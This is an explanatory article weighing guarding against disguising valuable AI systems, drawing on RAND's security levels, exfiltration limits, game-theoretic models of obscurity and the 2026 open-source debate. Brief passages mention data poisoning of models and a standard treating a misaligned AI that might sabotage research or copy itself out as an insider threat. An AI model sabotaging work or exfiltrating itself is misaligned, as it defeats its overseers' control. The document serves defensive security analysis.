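# Hiding or guarding a valuable AI system: when disguise protects it and when it fails

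## What is being protected, from whom, and by what means

The owner of a valuable AI system can guard it with walls, locks, encryption and checks on who gets in, assuming that attackers know where it is. The owner can also hide it, usually by making it look like ordinary equipment that nobody would bother to attack. Guards and fences reveal where the valuable system is, while a disguised system has little other protection once somebody recognises it. The choice is much older than AI, but with AI, what needs protecting varies unusually widely, from a file that fits on a portable drive to a campus that draws as much power as a city.

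### From a file to a campus

An AI model consists mostly of *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its job. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, noted in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the weight files of leading models reach terabytes, and expected them to grow. A thief who gets the file avoids nearly all the cost of developing the model. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), a news report citing the Financial Times, puts the investment behind the most powerful models in the billions of dollars. To use a stolen copy, the thief needs computers to run it on and the model's architecture (the structure into which the numbers fit), which RAND thought an attacker might work out from the weights. Because the original stays in place, the owner may not notice the theft. The owner also cannot recall the copy or stop the thief from removing its safeguards.

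The file's size gives some protection. IAPS's think-tank report *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in conversation, and that moving it out unnoticed is hard. Sending a terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but about three months at one megabit per second. For this reason, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, require the most sensitive systems to have a physical limit on how much data can leave the enclosure, which still holds if the other defences fail. But copies do not always stay inside enclosures. The speaker in *Security*, a talk from May 2025, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines, including laptops. The file's size also does not protect the secret of where a copy is kept, since an address fits in one sentence.

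The next larger thing to protect is a server or a rack. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026), which summarises a model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, describes a standard cabinet as four AI servers with 32 graphics processors between them. One or a few such servers can hold a complete large model in memory. The owner can replace a destroyed server, but a burglar who steals one might get the whole model, though only if the drives hold the weights unencrypted or the burglar also finds the keys.

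A small data centre with a hundred such cabinets has 3,200 processors. At this size the owner begins to worry about the service as well as the file, because customers or public bodies may depend on the service from hour to hour. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) uses the phrase "continuity of compute" for keeping such sites running through attacks and accidents. A saboteur may cut the cooling, which the owner notices at once, or corrupt the model so that it keeps working but gives bad results. One way to corrupt a model is data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in its training data. Research cited by Help Net Security found that the number of examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant however large the training set is. This kind of sabotage takes few resources, and the attacker need not go near the building.

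The largest sites are gigawatt campuses. The same researchers estimate that Project Rainier, which Anthropic and Amazon run in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, enough to fill nearly 15,000 of those cabinets. The site draws some 751 megawatts, and its address is public. Destruction becomes a serious possibility at this scale, and data centres have already come under attack. On 1 March 2026, Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, with outages across the region.

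Theft, sabotage and destruction correspond roughly to what security engineers call loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Thiergart and colleagues set all three properties as objectives, but guarding against one loss can make another more likely. An owner who fears destruction will want *dispersal*, meaning copies or parts of the system in several places, so that the system survives the loss of any one. An owner who fears theft will want to keep the system in as few places as possible. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways that thieves reach the weights, and advises companies to centralise copies on a small number of closely watched systems.

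### Attackers and security levels

Four kinds of attacker recur in this subject. An opportunist tries many targets and takes what is easy. A criminal group picks a target and works on it for money. An insider already has a badge or a password. A state has intelligence services, patience and, if needed, weapons.

Most of the field grades them on a scale from RAND's 2024 report. The report defines five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each a set of measures meant to stop operations in the category with the same number.

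| Category | Typical attacker | Size of one operation | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal group, or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money and far more access | SL3 |
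| OC4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure | SL4 |
| OC5 | Strongest states, top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | SL5 |

Attackers' budgets span a factor of a million, and those with more money are more likely to succeed. In its 30 May 2024 announcement of the report, RAND gave the example of an amateur who might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software a model runs on, while the most capable state would have more than an 80 percent chance. The top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the few they care about most. State attacks on a valuable system that is not a national priority for another country are therefore likely to be mostly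 OC4.

Insiders and criminal groups share a category because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures overlap only in part. The difference between them matters a lot when choosing between hiding and guarding a system, because a criminal group has to find the system first, while an insider may already know where it is, as may anyone the insider talks to. Disguise does very little against an *informed adversary*, meaning an attacker who knows or has heard that a disguised target exists or where it is.

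To build the levels, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. The experts estimated how feasible each was for each category of attacker. The researchers first placed each security measure in the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it counters, then adjusted the levels in further rounds with the experts. The levels are cumulative. SL2 restricts weights to servers. SL3 reduces the number of people with access to them and requires two independent layers of defence. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 eight, with the weights on a network cut off from the outside world except for production use.

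The framework's claims are more tentative at the higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed a great deal about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The 2024 framework also covers only theft, so it includes a break-in, because a thief might leave with the weights, but not a drone strike that only wrecks the building.

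Nothing has replaced the framework since, though several works have extended it:

- Thiergart and colleagues published a first draft of a detailed SL5 standard in March 2026. It keeps the OC5 attacker and widens the aim from theft to sabotage and loss of service. It also treats a misaligned AI model, one that might try to sabotage research or copy itself out, as a kind of insider, though it leaves specific defences to later versions.
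- Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, carried the five levels over to the techniques and know-how behind models. Their levels build on the ones for weights. The crucial difference is that know-how can leak in a short conversation, which also makes it a closer parallel than the weights file to the secret of a hidden location.
- RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turned the middle level into 262 specific controls against 31 kinds of attack, for companies to put in place within six to 12 months.
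- RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) revised the verdict on the top level. In 2024 RAND had called SL5 "currently not possible". The new report sets out an SL5 design for sites that only run finished models, and argues that owners can build them now with proven technology if they accept fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access.

Government work is at an earlier stage. At a workshop in July 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, grouped the SL5 draft, the SL3 standard and a data centre framework from its own AI centre in a single session (NIST, 2026). *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft from the same month (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), covers only the computing environment. It leaves the parts of a data centre that outsiders can see (the perimeter, building, power, cooling and staff) to a related initiative.

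According to ProtoThema, security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at level three or slightly below. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, a Hebrew account of the same Financial Times story, quotes a former US security official who says that neither company fully meets level three. The article adds that the Financial Times story contains no evidence of a theft. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly powerful, so the 2024 table may soon understate what an attacker can do with $10,000.

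### Guarding, hiding and disguising

*Hardening* covers every measure that makes an attack less likely to succeed even when the attacker knows where the target is. It includes guards, encryption, access control and nearly everything else in the bundles for SL1 to SL5. *Concealment* makes the target less likely to be found or recognised, for example by using an unmarked building or signing a contract in another company's name. *Disguise* is the kind of concealment that makes a valuable thing look like a common, cheap one, such as an AI server put in an office file server's casing and placed in the corner where a file server would usually stand. A *signature* is anything observable that can give the installation away despite the disguise, such as heat, power lines or network traffic.

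A *decoy* is the reverse of a disguise, a worthless object made to look valuable so that attackers waste effort on it or reveal themselves by touching it. Computer security engineers call the digital version a honeypot, and RAND asks for effective ones from SL3 upward. Decoys are one of the few forms of deception in the framework. Another is the SL4 requirement to treat details of the weight security system as sensitive, which hides how the protection works but not where the weights are.

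That last difference needs care, because people use the phrase *security through obscurity* for both. It means relying on the attacker's ignorance of a system's design, location or existence. The best-known argument against obscurity, Kerckhoffs's principle (a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except a key that can be changed), concerns design. It does not extend to location without further argument, for a few reasons.

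The same design is usually used in many places. If a thousand buildings use the same lock, a leaked drawing of it exposes all of them, while a leaked address exposes only one building. Publishing a design also has a benefit, because outside experts may find its faults before an enemy does, and publishing an address has no comparable benefit. However, an owner can replace a faulty lock or a stolen key fairly quickly, and can even move a file, but cannot move a campus. Once the location of one of the larger assets leaks, it cannot be made secret again.

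A company that sells access to a model cannot hide that the model exists. At most, it can hide where some of the copies are. A government with an undeclared programme might hide both the model's existence and the location of its copies, and its opponents would then not know there was anything to look for.

### Comparing the two by expected loss

A simple product puts guarding and hiding on the same footing:

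**expected loss = chance of being found and attacked × chance the attack succeeds × value lost**

Concealment aims to reduce the first factor, and hardening aims to reduce the second. Dispersal can reduce the third when the danger is destruction. The product excludes the cost of the measures, which an owner would have to add on both sides.

Suppose an AI system is worth $1 billion, and that if its owner guards it openly, an attack is certain and has a 5 percent chance of success. The expected loss is 0.05 × $1 billion, or $50 million. Now suppose the owner instead disguises the system and spends little on defences, so that an attacker who finds it succeeds 80 percent of the time. If *p* is the chance of discovery, the expected loss is *p* × 0.80 × $1 billion. Disguise therefore has the lower expected loss only when *p* is below 0.05 / 0.80, or 6.25 percent.

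That condition is hard to meet once more than one party is looking. If each searcher has an independent 1 percent chance of finding the system, the chance that at least one of *n* searchers finds it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. With six searchers, that chance is 5.9 percent and the expected loss is about $47 million, so disguise is slightly better than guarding. With seven, the chance is 6.8 percent and the expected loss is about $54 million, so guarding is better.

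The threshold depends on how well the system is guarded. If the guarded system falls only 1 percent of the time, disguise has to keep discovery below 1.25 percent, and two searchers are enough to exceed that. Against a strong state, the guarded system might fall half the time, which raises the threshold to 62.5 percent. Disguise then remains the better choice until there are 98 searchers. Poor guarding therefore favors disguise, unless that state is also much better at searching, which it probably is.

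Two assumptions in the example may not hold. The first is that the searchers are independent. If they all buy the same satellite images, seven are hardly better than one, and if one publishes the address, all the others have it. The second is that 5 percent is the guarded system's total risk, however many attackers come. RAND warns that its feasibility scores describe a single operation, and that many attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. If each of seven attackers had a separate 5 percent chance against the guarded system, at least one would succeed about 30 percent of the time. An attack on the disguised system would succeed about 5.5 percent of the time, as long as whoever found it kept the discovery secret. Real attackers' chances are probably partly linked, because they face the same defenses, and whatever stops one or lets one in will often do the same for the next.

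## The case for guarding and assuming the attacker knows the location

Supporters of guarding accept that hiding a valuable system can work for a time, but argue that the owner should choose defences that would still work if an attacker knew the location, because eventually one will. The argument began with military ciphers, and later writers extended it to software and then to physical sites.

### From ciphers to buildings

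In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. Armies had begun to send large numbers of messages by telegraph, and the enemy could capture their codebooks on the battlefield. The second rule, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a cipher should cause no trouble if the enemy got hold of it. The third was that the people using the cipher should be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they liked. The second rule depends on the third because an army still has to keep something secret, and a key is small and can be replaced.

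The mathematician Claude Shannon shortened the principle in 1949 to "the enemy knows the system". Designers are meant to assume this whether or not it is true in a given case. For example, the US security researcher Steven Bellovin said in 2009 that a former official of the National Security Agency's computer security centre had told him the agency assumed the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin.

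In *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, Bellovin and Bush (2002) also argued that hiding a flaw makes it less likely that anyone will fix it and more likely that someone will exploit it. Knowledge of flaws spreads quickly in parts of the hacker world, where people gain status by passing it on, while security professionals who keep quiet leave other defenders ignorant. Bellovin and Bush thought such secrecy had probably delayed cryptographic protection for the domain name system, the internet's address book. They still wanted manufacturers to get a short private warning before a flaw was published.

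All of this concerns designs and their flaws, but the slogan that grew out of it, "no security through obscurity", is broader. *Security Through Obscurity*, from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, traces the slogan to Kerckhoffs's narrower point about cryptographic algorithms. Its author accepts some of the blame for spreading the slogan through talks in 1990 and a book in 1991.

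The cryptographer Bruce Schneier applied the argument to physical sites. In June 2004 the US Department of Homeland Security urged regulators to keep reports of network outages secret, for fear of giving terrorists a map of targets. In *The Non-Security of Secrecy* (2004), Schneier objected that a lost secret is lost forever, along with any security that depended on it. A key is a good secret because it is short and easy to change. He also doubted that the locations were secret. Power, water and telephone networks have heavily connected hubs, which attackers already target. He argued that hiding these hubs is futile, so the owners should identify and protect them. He conceded only that secrecy may stop "dumb" terrorists, who could not find the weak points themselves.

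The argument about lost secrets applies especially strongly to a large data centre, because its owner cannot move it. The owner may also never learn that the address has leaked, since nothing happens until somebody uses it. Keys can also leak without the owner noticing, but an owner can generate a new one in seconds and re-encrypt a terabyte of weights in hours, which is quick enough to do on a schedule, whether or not a key has leaked.

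Changing a key does not help if a thief has already copied the encrypted weights and later obtains the old key. The owner has to replace keys before they leak, and destroy the old ones.

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes a precedent closer to disguise than software flaws are. Organisations used to publish records about people after removing their identities, expecting this to keep them anonymous. From around 2000, researchers re-identified individuals in data released by AOL, Netflix and others. In one case they identified people in US medical records from date of birth, gender and zip code. No technique gave perfect anonymity once researchers had studied it, and nobody could take back data already published. A disguised server has a similar weakness, because its electricity use, deliveries and visitors might each look normal for an office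 while the combination fits very few offices.

### What guarding an AI system involves

Suppose a criminal group knows the building, the floor and the rack where a model runs. The group can try to break in, enter over the network, or recruit somebody who works there. A guarded site needs a defence against each of these.

Physical barriers protect a site by delaying intruders. A burglar with the right tools can eventually get through any fence, door or steel cage, so sensors must detect the burglar early enough that the remaining barriers take longer to cross than the guards take to arrive. If it takes ten minutes to reach the racks after the first alarm and the guards need five, the burglar fails despite knowing the address. Fences don't stop missiles, however, and protecting a building from a state's weapons costs far more than protecting it from burglars.

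If the burglar steals the drives, encryption at rest can make them useless, because they hold only scrambled data and the key is in a separate tamper-resistant device. This closely follows Kerckhoffs's third rule. The weights are a poor choice of secret because they are large, exist in several copies and are very expensive to replace. Encryption lets the owner protect a short key instead.

A chip normally has to decrypt the weights to use them, so the owner also needs encryption in use, which engineers call confidential computing. The processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the machine's administrators and operating system cannot read. To get the key, it must send a signed measurement of the software it is running. The key device releases the key only if the measurement matches a list of approved software. An intruder who takes over the operating system therefore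 still cannot read the weights.

That protection depends on the chip, and IAPS is doubtful about today's chips. In a side-channel attack, attackers measure a processor's power use or electromagnetic emissions to work out secrets such as encryption keys. The think tank, which drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, judges AI hardware to be poorly defended against these attacks. It adds that independent researchers have trouble studying the problem because manufacturers keep their designs private. AI owners are thus relying on the kind of unexamined design that Bellovin and Bush warned about. Side-channel attacks are also one case where knowing the address helps the attacker, who may need to get an instrument near the machine, though a wide perimeter makes that harder.

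The owner can watch the remaining ways in more closely if there are few of them. RAND's advice to centralise copies of the weights serves this purpose. Besides the main network connection, IAPS lists other routes out of a data centre, including covert channels and the management networks that technicians use to run the machines. Software has entrances too, and closing an unneeded one protects against every flaw behind it, including flaws that nobody has found. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic used its model Claude to examine 25 open-source projects, among them OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote access. Strangers could reach 4,500 lines of experimental OpenSSH code before the server had checked whether its settings allowed that code. The developers' fix put about 20 percent of the code out of reach of anyone who had not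 logged in.

A limit on outgoing data helps when an intruder has already got in. A site that answers a million questions a day, with 4 kilobytes of text in each answer, sends out 4 gigabytes a day, so a terabyte of weights equals 250 days of output. A thief who hid the weights in 1 percent of that traffic would need about 68 years to get them out. The owner can set the limit slightly above normal traffic with little effect on users. A site that trains models and sends them elsewhere has to move much larger files, so this measure suits sites that only run finished models.

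Two-person authorisation guards against insiders. The system allows someone to copy the weights, release a key or change the approved software only if two people approve it separately. If one employee in a hundred would take a bribe, the chance that two picked at random would both take it is one in 10,000. The real protection is weaker, because an attacker would not pick at random and two colleagues may share a grievance. Even so, the attacker has to approach a second person, who may report the attempt.

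Hardware compromised before it arrives gets past much of this protection. IAPS warns that attackers may tamper with chips, cables, or cooling and power equipment before installation, and recommends moving the supply of key components out of China. It also thinks the data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand attacks by states. Companies underinvest because other people bear part of the losses from a breach, and foreign actors frequently get into even high-security government systems. Arguing for guarding therefore partly means arguing for measures that many owners have not yet taken.

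An owner who guards a system openly gets some benefits that an owner who hides it cannot. Outsiders can test the defences, and IAPS expects a common standard to let companies prove their security to investors, insurers and customers. The same openness may help an attacker choose a target, and the political scientist Robert Powell has modelled how defensive spending can reveal useful information to attackers.

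### Park and Park's model

For decades the case against obscurity rested mostly on experience. Data are scarce because nobody can observe how an open system would have fared if its owner had closed it. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) use game theory to build what they describe as the first rigorous model. Sunoo Park also co-wrote *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* with two other researchers.

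The players are hackers looking for flaws. Good hackers report flaws so that somebody can fix them, while bad hackers exploit or sell them. Each hacker is bad with probability β. Both types have the same range of skill, but bad hackers tend to gain more from finding a flaw, since a serious one can sell for far more than a researcher earns by reporting it.

Each hacker picks one system to search, or none. Searching an open system is free, and searching a closed one costs *k*. That cost includes the effort of working without documentation, but it also depends on how the company treats researchers. Threatening to sue them makes a system more closed, and paying them for reports makes it more open.

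The first hacker to find a flaw in a system "wins" it. If *n* hackers search the same system, hacker *i* wins with probability

**pᵢ = w(sᵢ) / [w(s₁) + w(s₂) + … + w(sₙ)]**

where *s* is skill and *w* is a weight that rises with skill. It works like a raffle in which better hackers hold more tickets. A hacker with weight 2 who faces two rivals with weight 1 wins half the time. Park and Park count a system as more secure if a good hacker is more likely to win it and a bad hacker less likely.

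The simple version has two hackers and two systems, identical except that one is open and the other closed. A win is worth V_B to a bad hacker and V_G to a good one, with V_B larger. The closed system is attractive because there may be less competition for it. A hacker chooses it when the improvement in the chance of winning, multiplied by the prize, is greater than *k*. Because the bad hacker's prize is larger, a smaller improvement is enough to make the bad hacker choose the closed system.

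For example, suppose the two hackers are equally skilled and a flaw is worth $1 million to a bad hacker and $100,000 to a good one. Searching the closed system costs $200,000, and the rival is searching the open one. A bad hacker can expect $500,000 from joining the rival but would clear $800,000 by searching the closed system alone, so he chooses the closed system. A good hacker can expect $50,000 from the open system but would lose $100,000 on the closed one, so he searches the open one.

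Lemma 1 states the general result for two hackers. If V_B is at least 2*k*, the winner of the closed system, if it has one, is more likely to be bad than the winner of the open system. The proof looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no hacker could improve on by changing only their own. Both hackers always searching the closed system is not an equilibrium, because either could switch to the open one, win for certain and save *k*. Both always searching the open system is not an equilibrium either, because the least skilled bad hacker would win there less than half the time, and could switch to the closed system and get V_B − *k* for certain, which is at least half of V_B. So at some skill levels, bad hackers must choose the closed system and good hackers must choose the open one.

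Economists call this adverse selection. The difficulty of getting in deters people who expect to gain little, and those people would have been more likely to report the flaw.

Theorem 2 extends the result to many systems, with different values and costs, and to a random number of hackers that averages λ. Each hacker now has a personal level of motivation, which multiplies the value of the system. Some good hackers care more than some bad ones, but bad hackers tend to have higher motivation. The first part of the theorem applies whenever closed systems attract any hackers at all:

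**BadWin(closed) > β > BadWin(open)**

BadWin is the share of the value won that goes to bad hackers. If a fifth of hackers are bad, they take more than a fifth of the value won from closed systems and less than a fifth of the value won from open ones.

The second part compares individual systems. If there are enough hackers, and very high motivation is more common among the bad ones, each open system is more likely than any closed system to have a good hacker as its winner and less likely to have a bad one. The number of hackers matters because a closed system that nobody searches has no bad winner. The chance of that falls quickly as more hackers take part, and it is below 0.7 percent if an average of five search a system.

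Park and Park also calculated how many hackers would be enough in a case with one open and one closed system, each worth 1, where a fifth of hackers are bad. These are their figures when the most skilled hacker has twice the weight of the least skilled:

| Average motivation (good / bad) | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 / 2.0 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| 1.5 / 2.0 | 14 | 16 | 24 |
| 1.9 / 2.0 | 31 | 54 | 222 |

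Park and Park regard these as conservative upper bounds. The bounds are small when bad hackers have much more to gain than good ones, which seems realistic for popular software. They are larger when the two groups have similar motives and searching is expensive. In the most demanding case they tried, with a wider gap in skill, the bound is 4,303.

### Does the result apply to a hidden location?

The model covers systems that everybody knows exist, though some owners hide how they work. Applying it to a hidden building raises several problems, the most serious of which involves the good hackers. In software, a good hacker's report leads to a repair. The people most likely to spot a disguised data centre from outside are journalists, hobbyists and analysts of satellite images, and many of them would publish what they found. Even if they told only the owner, there would be little to repair,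 since the building would still be there. The owner could hire testers to look for giveaways such as waste heat, and fix those, but each tester would be another person who knew the secret.

Lemma 1 can fail when the entry cost *k* is more than half of V_B, because both hackers may then prefer the open system and leave the closed one alone. Disguise is meant to produce this outcome. Suppose an AI server is hidden in one of 1,000 similar offices, and each office costs $20,000 to check. A thief who checks them in random order will search about 500 on average, at a cost of $10 million. If the model is worth $15 million to the thief, that leaves $5 million. Competing with one equally skilled rival for a similar model at a known site is worth $7.5 million if the attempt costs nothing, so the thief leaves the hidden server alone.

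This deterrence is fragile. If ten equally skilled thieves are after the known model, each can expect only $1.5 million from it, and the hidden server becomes the better target. If a thief wants one particular model and every copy is hidden, there is no easier target, so the search is worthwhile whenever it costs less than the full $15 million. Once somebody reveals the address, the cost of the search falls from $10 million to $20,000.

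The general model avoids the problem of high entry costs by placing no upper limit on motivation, so there may always be a hacker who finds the search worthwhile. Park and Park show that the comparison between systems still holds with a limit, if the limit is high enough. For example, if a fifth of hackers are bad, and a good hacker is at most half as likely as a bad one to have very high motivation, the largest possible prize must be more than 2.5 times the entry cost. That condition probably holds for a state that wants a leading model, but it may well fail for a burglar who sells stolen computers.

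A guarded data centre does not fit the model's idea of an open system either. In the model, searching an open system costs nothing, whereas guards and encryption are meant to make an attack expensive. Park and Park acknowledge that their result does not automatically hold if every hacker has to pay even a small amount to search the open system, although they expect it to hold in practice. Guarding a site imposes a large cost on every attacker. The theorem therefore supports publishing the design of the locks for others to examine, but is much less relevant to whether to publish the address.

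The selection effect also applies to locations. Whoever pays for a long and uncertain search probably expects to gain a lot from it, so the person who finds a well-disguised system is likely to be a determined attacker with money. An owner who relied on the disguise and spent less on locks would be poorly prepared for that attacker. But the attackers who gave up searching were real threats too, and the legal scholar Peter Swire has described conditions under which secrecy helps the defender.

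### Secrecy arguments from AI companies

AI companies commonly keep their training methods and data private. Hall and colleagues compare the arguments for this secrecy with those that software and hardware makers used earlier. One argument is that disclosure would give away trade secrets and make companies less willing to invest. Hall and colleagues reply that computer security became much more open despite the same objection, and that this does not seem to have crippled the industry.

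The second argument is that explaining how an AI system works would help people misuse it. Hall and colleagues find only a limited parallel in the long debate over encrypted messaging and the anonymity network Tor. Security researchers overwhelmingly supported developing those tools, because the features that help criminals also protect dissidents and journalists. Hall and colleagues accept that the answer depends on context, and that fears of existential risk from AI have no counterpart in security.

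They also discuss how the speed of AI development leaves little time for outside scrutiny. The security field learned to slow down after several hastily built systems turned out to have serious flaws, and they think the delays were worth it.

Their reply on trade secrets is persuasive for methods and test results, but less so for weights. A company can publish a security protocol and still have a product to sell, but it loses much of its product if its weights become public. Hall and colleagues state that their subject is transparency rather than the protection of AI systems, and that their principles leave room for keeping some details secret. They grant that hiding a design is "in a technical sense correct" as an extra layer. If an owner has already installed the best available defences, keeping quiet about them may slow an attacker down, but relying on that secrecy is dangerous. RAND's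 SL4 rule about keeping details of the security system confidential is consistent with this, since it comes on top of four independent layers of defence.

They identify one difficulty that security engineers have not had to face. Developers train AI systems to score well on chosen measures, and anyone who knows the measures can game them. Publishing the measures could therefore make the system worse at its job, but outsiders cannot fully evaluate it without them.

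Restrictions on researchers are useful evidence for choosing between hiding and guarding an AI system. The terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and some researchers have been told to remove parts of their findings. By Park and Park's reasoning, such rules deter good hackers, who have reputations to lose and can be sued, but hardly deter criminals who are already breaking the law. The rules could therefore leave a larger share of the search for flaws to criminals, even if the system were technically easy to examine.

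### The 2026 dispute over closing source code

In 2026 software companies began to argue about whether AI had changed the balance between openness and secrecy. Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, had published its source code for five years. OECD's *Cal.com Closes Source Code Due to AI-Driven Security Threats* (2026) records that the company stopped in April, saying that AI systems could now find and exploit flaws very quickly.

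In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet argued for the company that skilled hackers used to need a lot of time to exploit an application and lacked the patience to find every flaw, but that anyone can now point an AI system at published code and have it search methodically. Pumfleet compared open code to handing attackers "the blueprints to the vault", and cited a 27-year-old flaw that AI had found in the BSD operating system, along with working attacks that it produced within hours. Cal.com still publishes a version for hobbyists, called Cal.diy, but the code that serves its customers has diverged, with major rewrites of how it handles logins and data.

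In a press report carried by Slashdot, the chief executive of Hex Security says open-source applications are five to ten times easier to exploit than closed ones. The quotation comes with no method or data, and the executive runs a security company, so the figure deserves little weight.

Discourse (2026), which makes discussion-forum software, instead kept its code open. Over several months, its team had used AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic to find and fix a very large number of hidden flaws. Discourse also argued that closing the code would not stop AI from finding flaws, because the same models can examine a compiled program (the form that runs on a computer) or probe a web service by sending it requests.

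The central disagreement is over how much AI loses by working without the source code, and the evidence is indirect. FOSS Force's *Fresh Eyes on Old Code* (2026) reports that Microsoft used more than 100 specialised AI agents to examine its own private software. The agents helped researchers find 16 unknown flaws in the parts of Windows that handle networking and logins. Four were critical and allowed remote attackers to run their own code. Closed software evidently contains serious flaws that AI can find, but Microsoft has the source code, so this does not show that an outsider would have found the same flaws as easily.

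The Microsoft case supports one argument for closing the source. In Park and Park's model, the good hackers are outsiders and the owner does not search for flaws. An owner with AI can now do much of the work that used to need volunteers, while attackers must work without the code. If that advantage is large, closing the source could make a system safer even though it drives good outsiders away.

Pumfleet's own account includes a reason to doubt this. He complains that each AI security product finds different flaws, so no single one can establish what is secure. If so, an owner who runs one or two will miss some flaws, and a larger crowd of searchers is still valuable. Attackers can also keep copies of everything Cal.com published in its first five years, though the rewrites make those copies less useful.

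Openness also depends on somebody making the repairs, and a surge in reports has made that harder. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* reports that OpenSSL, which provides encryption for much of the internet, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and as many as 70 a month in 2026. Of a little over 400 reports in 12 months, 43 led to an entry in the public catalogue of flaws. Engineers had to assess the others too, and proving that a suspected flaw is harmless can take longer than confirming a real one.

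Other projects have cut back on what they accept. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying people who found flaws because of poor and sometimes invented reports. Google suspended its rewards for open-source flaws from 1 October 2026. Both decisions make ethical hacking less attractive. The same article cites an IBM executive who says attackers can now exploit a flaw in as little as 29 minutes.

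Park and Park's model ends when a flaw is discovered, so it does not cover flaws that good hackers report but nobody fixes. They suggest that a backlog of such flaws might discourage good hackers, that AI might make attacks more profitable for bad ones, and that both changes would strengthen their result. This follows within their model, since both changes widen the gap in motivation between good and bad hackers. But the backlog also reduces the benefit of a good hacker finding a flaw first, especially if a bad hacker can find the same flaw a week later.

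Filtering the reports seems to help. *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*, a Czech news article from Centrum.cz, describes a test in November 2026 in which Microsoft and GitHub ran an AI system on six open-source projects. The system flagged 9,791 possible problems. After automatic sorting and a check by specialists, the maintainers received 99 reports, each with a proposed fix, and had dealt with 55 of them by 15 November. Open code can therefore benefit from outside searchers if somebody pays for the sorting.

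On balance, Discourse has the better argument for widely used software that has people to maintain it. Cal.com's position is more reasonable for a small company that can scan its own code but can't handle a large number of reports. Cal.com's secret is also easier to renew than an address, because if its code leaks, the company can keep rewriting it, and each change makes the stolen copy less accurate.

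## The case for disguise

An attacker has to notice a target, recognise it and decide that it is worth the trouble before testing its defences. Supporters of disguise want to stop the attack at one of these steps. They argue that most attackers choose among the targets they have noticed, and so never consider a valuable machine that looks dull.

A burglar who can tell an AI server from an ordinary one will take the AI server, because it is worth far more. An ordinary company server costs between several thousand and tens of thousands of dollars, according to Kleyman (2026) in *The New Front Line*, an article for a data centre trade association. A single Nvidia DGX B200, which holds eight AI processors, costs about half a million. If both sit in the same plain casing, the burglar has no reason to prefer either, and one who came for laptops will probably leave both.

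Disguise is also cheap. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which at $40 an hour costs about $350,000 a year. If the machine and the model on it are worth $2 million together, the post is worth paying for only if it lowers the yearly chance of losing them by at least 17.5 percentage points, and few offices face a risk that high. A plain casing and a delivery in another company's name might cost $5,000, which is worth paying if it lowers the chance by a quarter of a point. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of disguise, because guards are among the most expensive forms of protection. Encrypting the drives, for example, costs very little, and the owner should do it in any case. The saving also matters less as the system's value rises. For a system worth $2 billion, the same guard post would justify its cost by lowering the yearly risk by less than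 0.02 points.

Disguise can also prevent an attack before any other defense is needed. A lock or an encryption chip may have a fault that nobody discovers until an attack, and preventing attacks reduces the chance that someone exploits it. Even a failed attack can injure staff or interrupt the service.

Kerckhoffs's principle is only a partial objection to disguise. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from the university's technology policy centre, defends the principle but points out that sometimes no key is available. An army cannot encrypt a troopship crossing an ocean, so it has to keep the route secret. Similarly, a data centre's owner can encrypt the weights but not the building. A troopship is easier to protect this way, though, because it can take another route on its next voyage and each secret has to last only until the ship arrives, while the building's has to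 last for decades.

### Pavlovic's game

In *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011), the computer scientist Dusko Pavlovic doubts that Kerckhoffs's principle describes security well in general. He treats security as a game in which each player has a *type* and some *secrets*. A poker player's secrets are her cards, and her type is how she plays, such as how readily she takes risks. In a game of imperfect information, the players know each other's types but not each other's secrets, while in a game of incomplete information they know neither.

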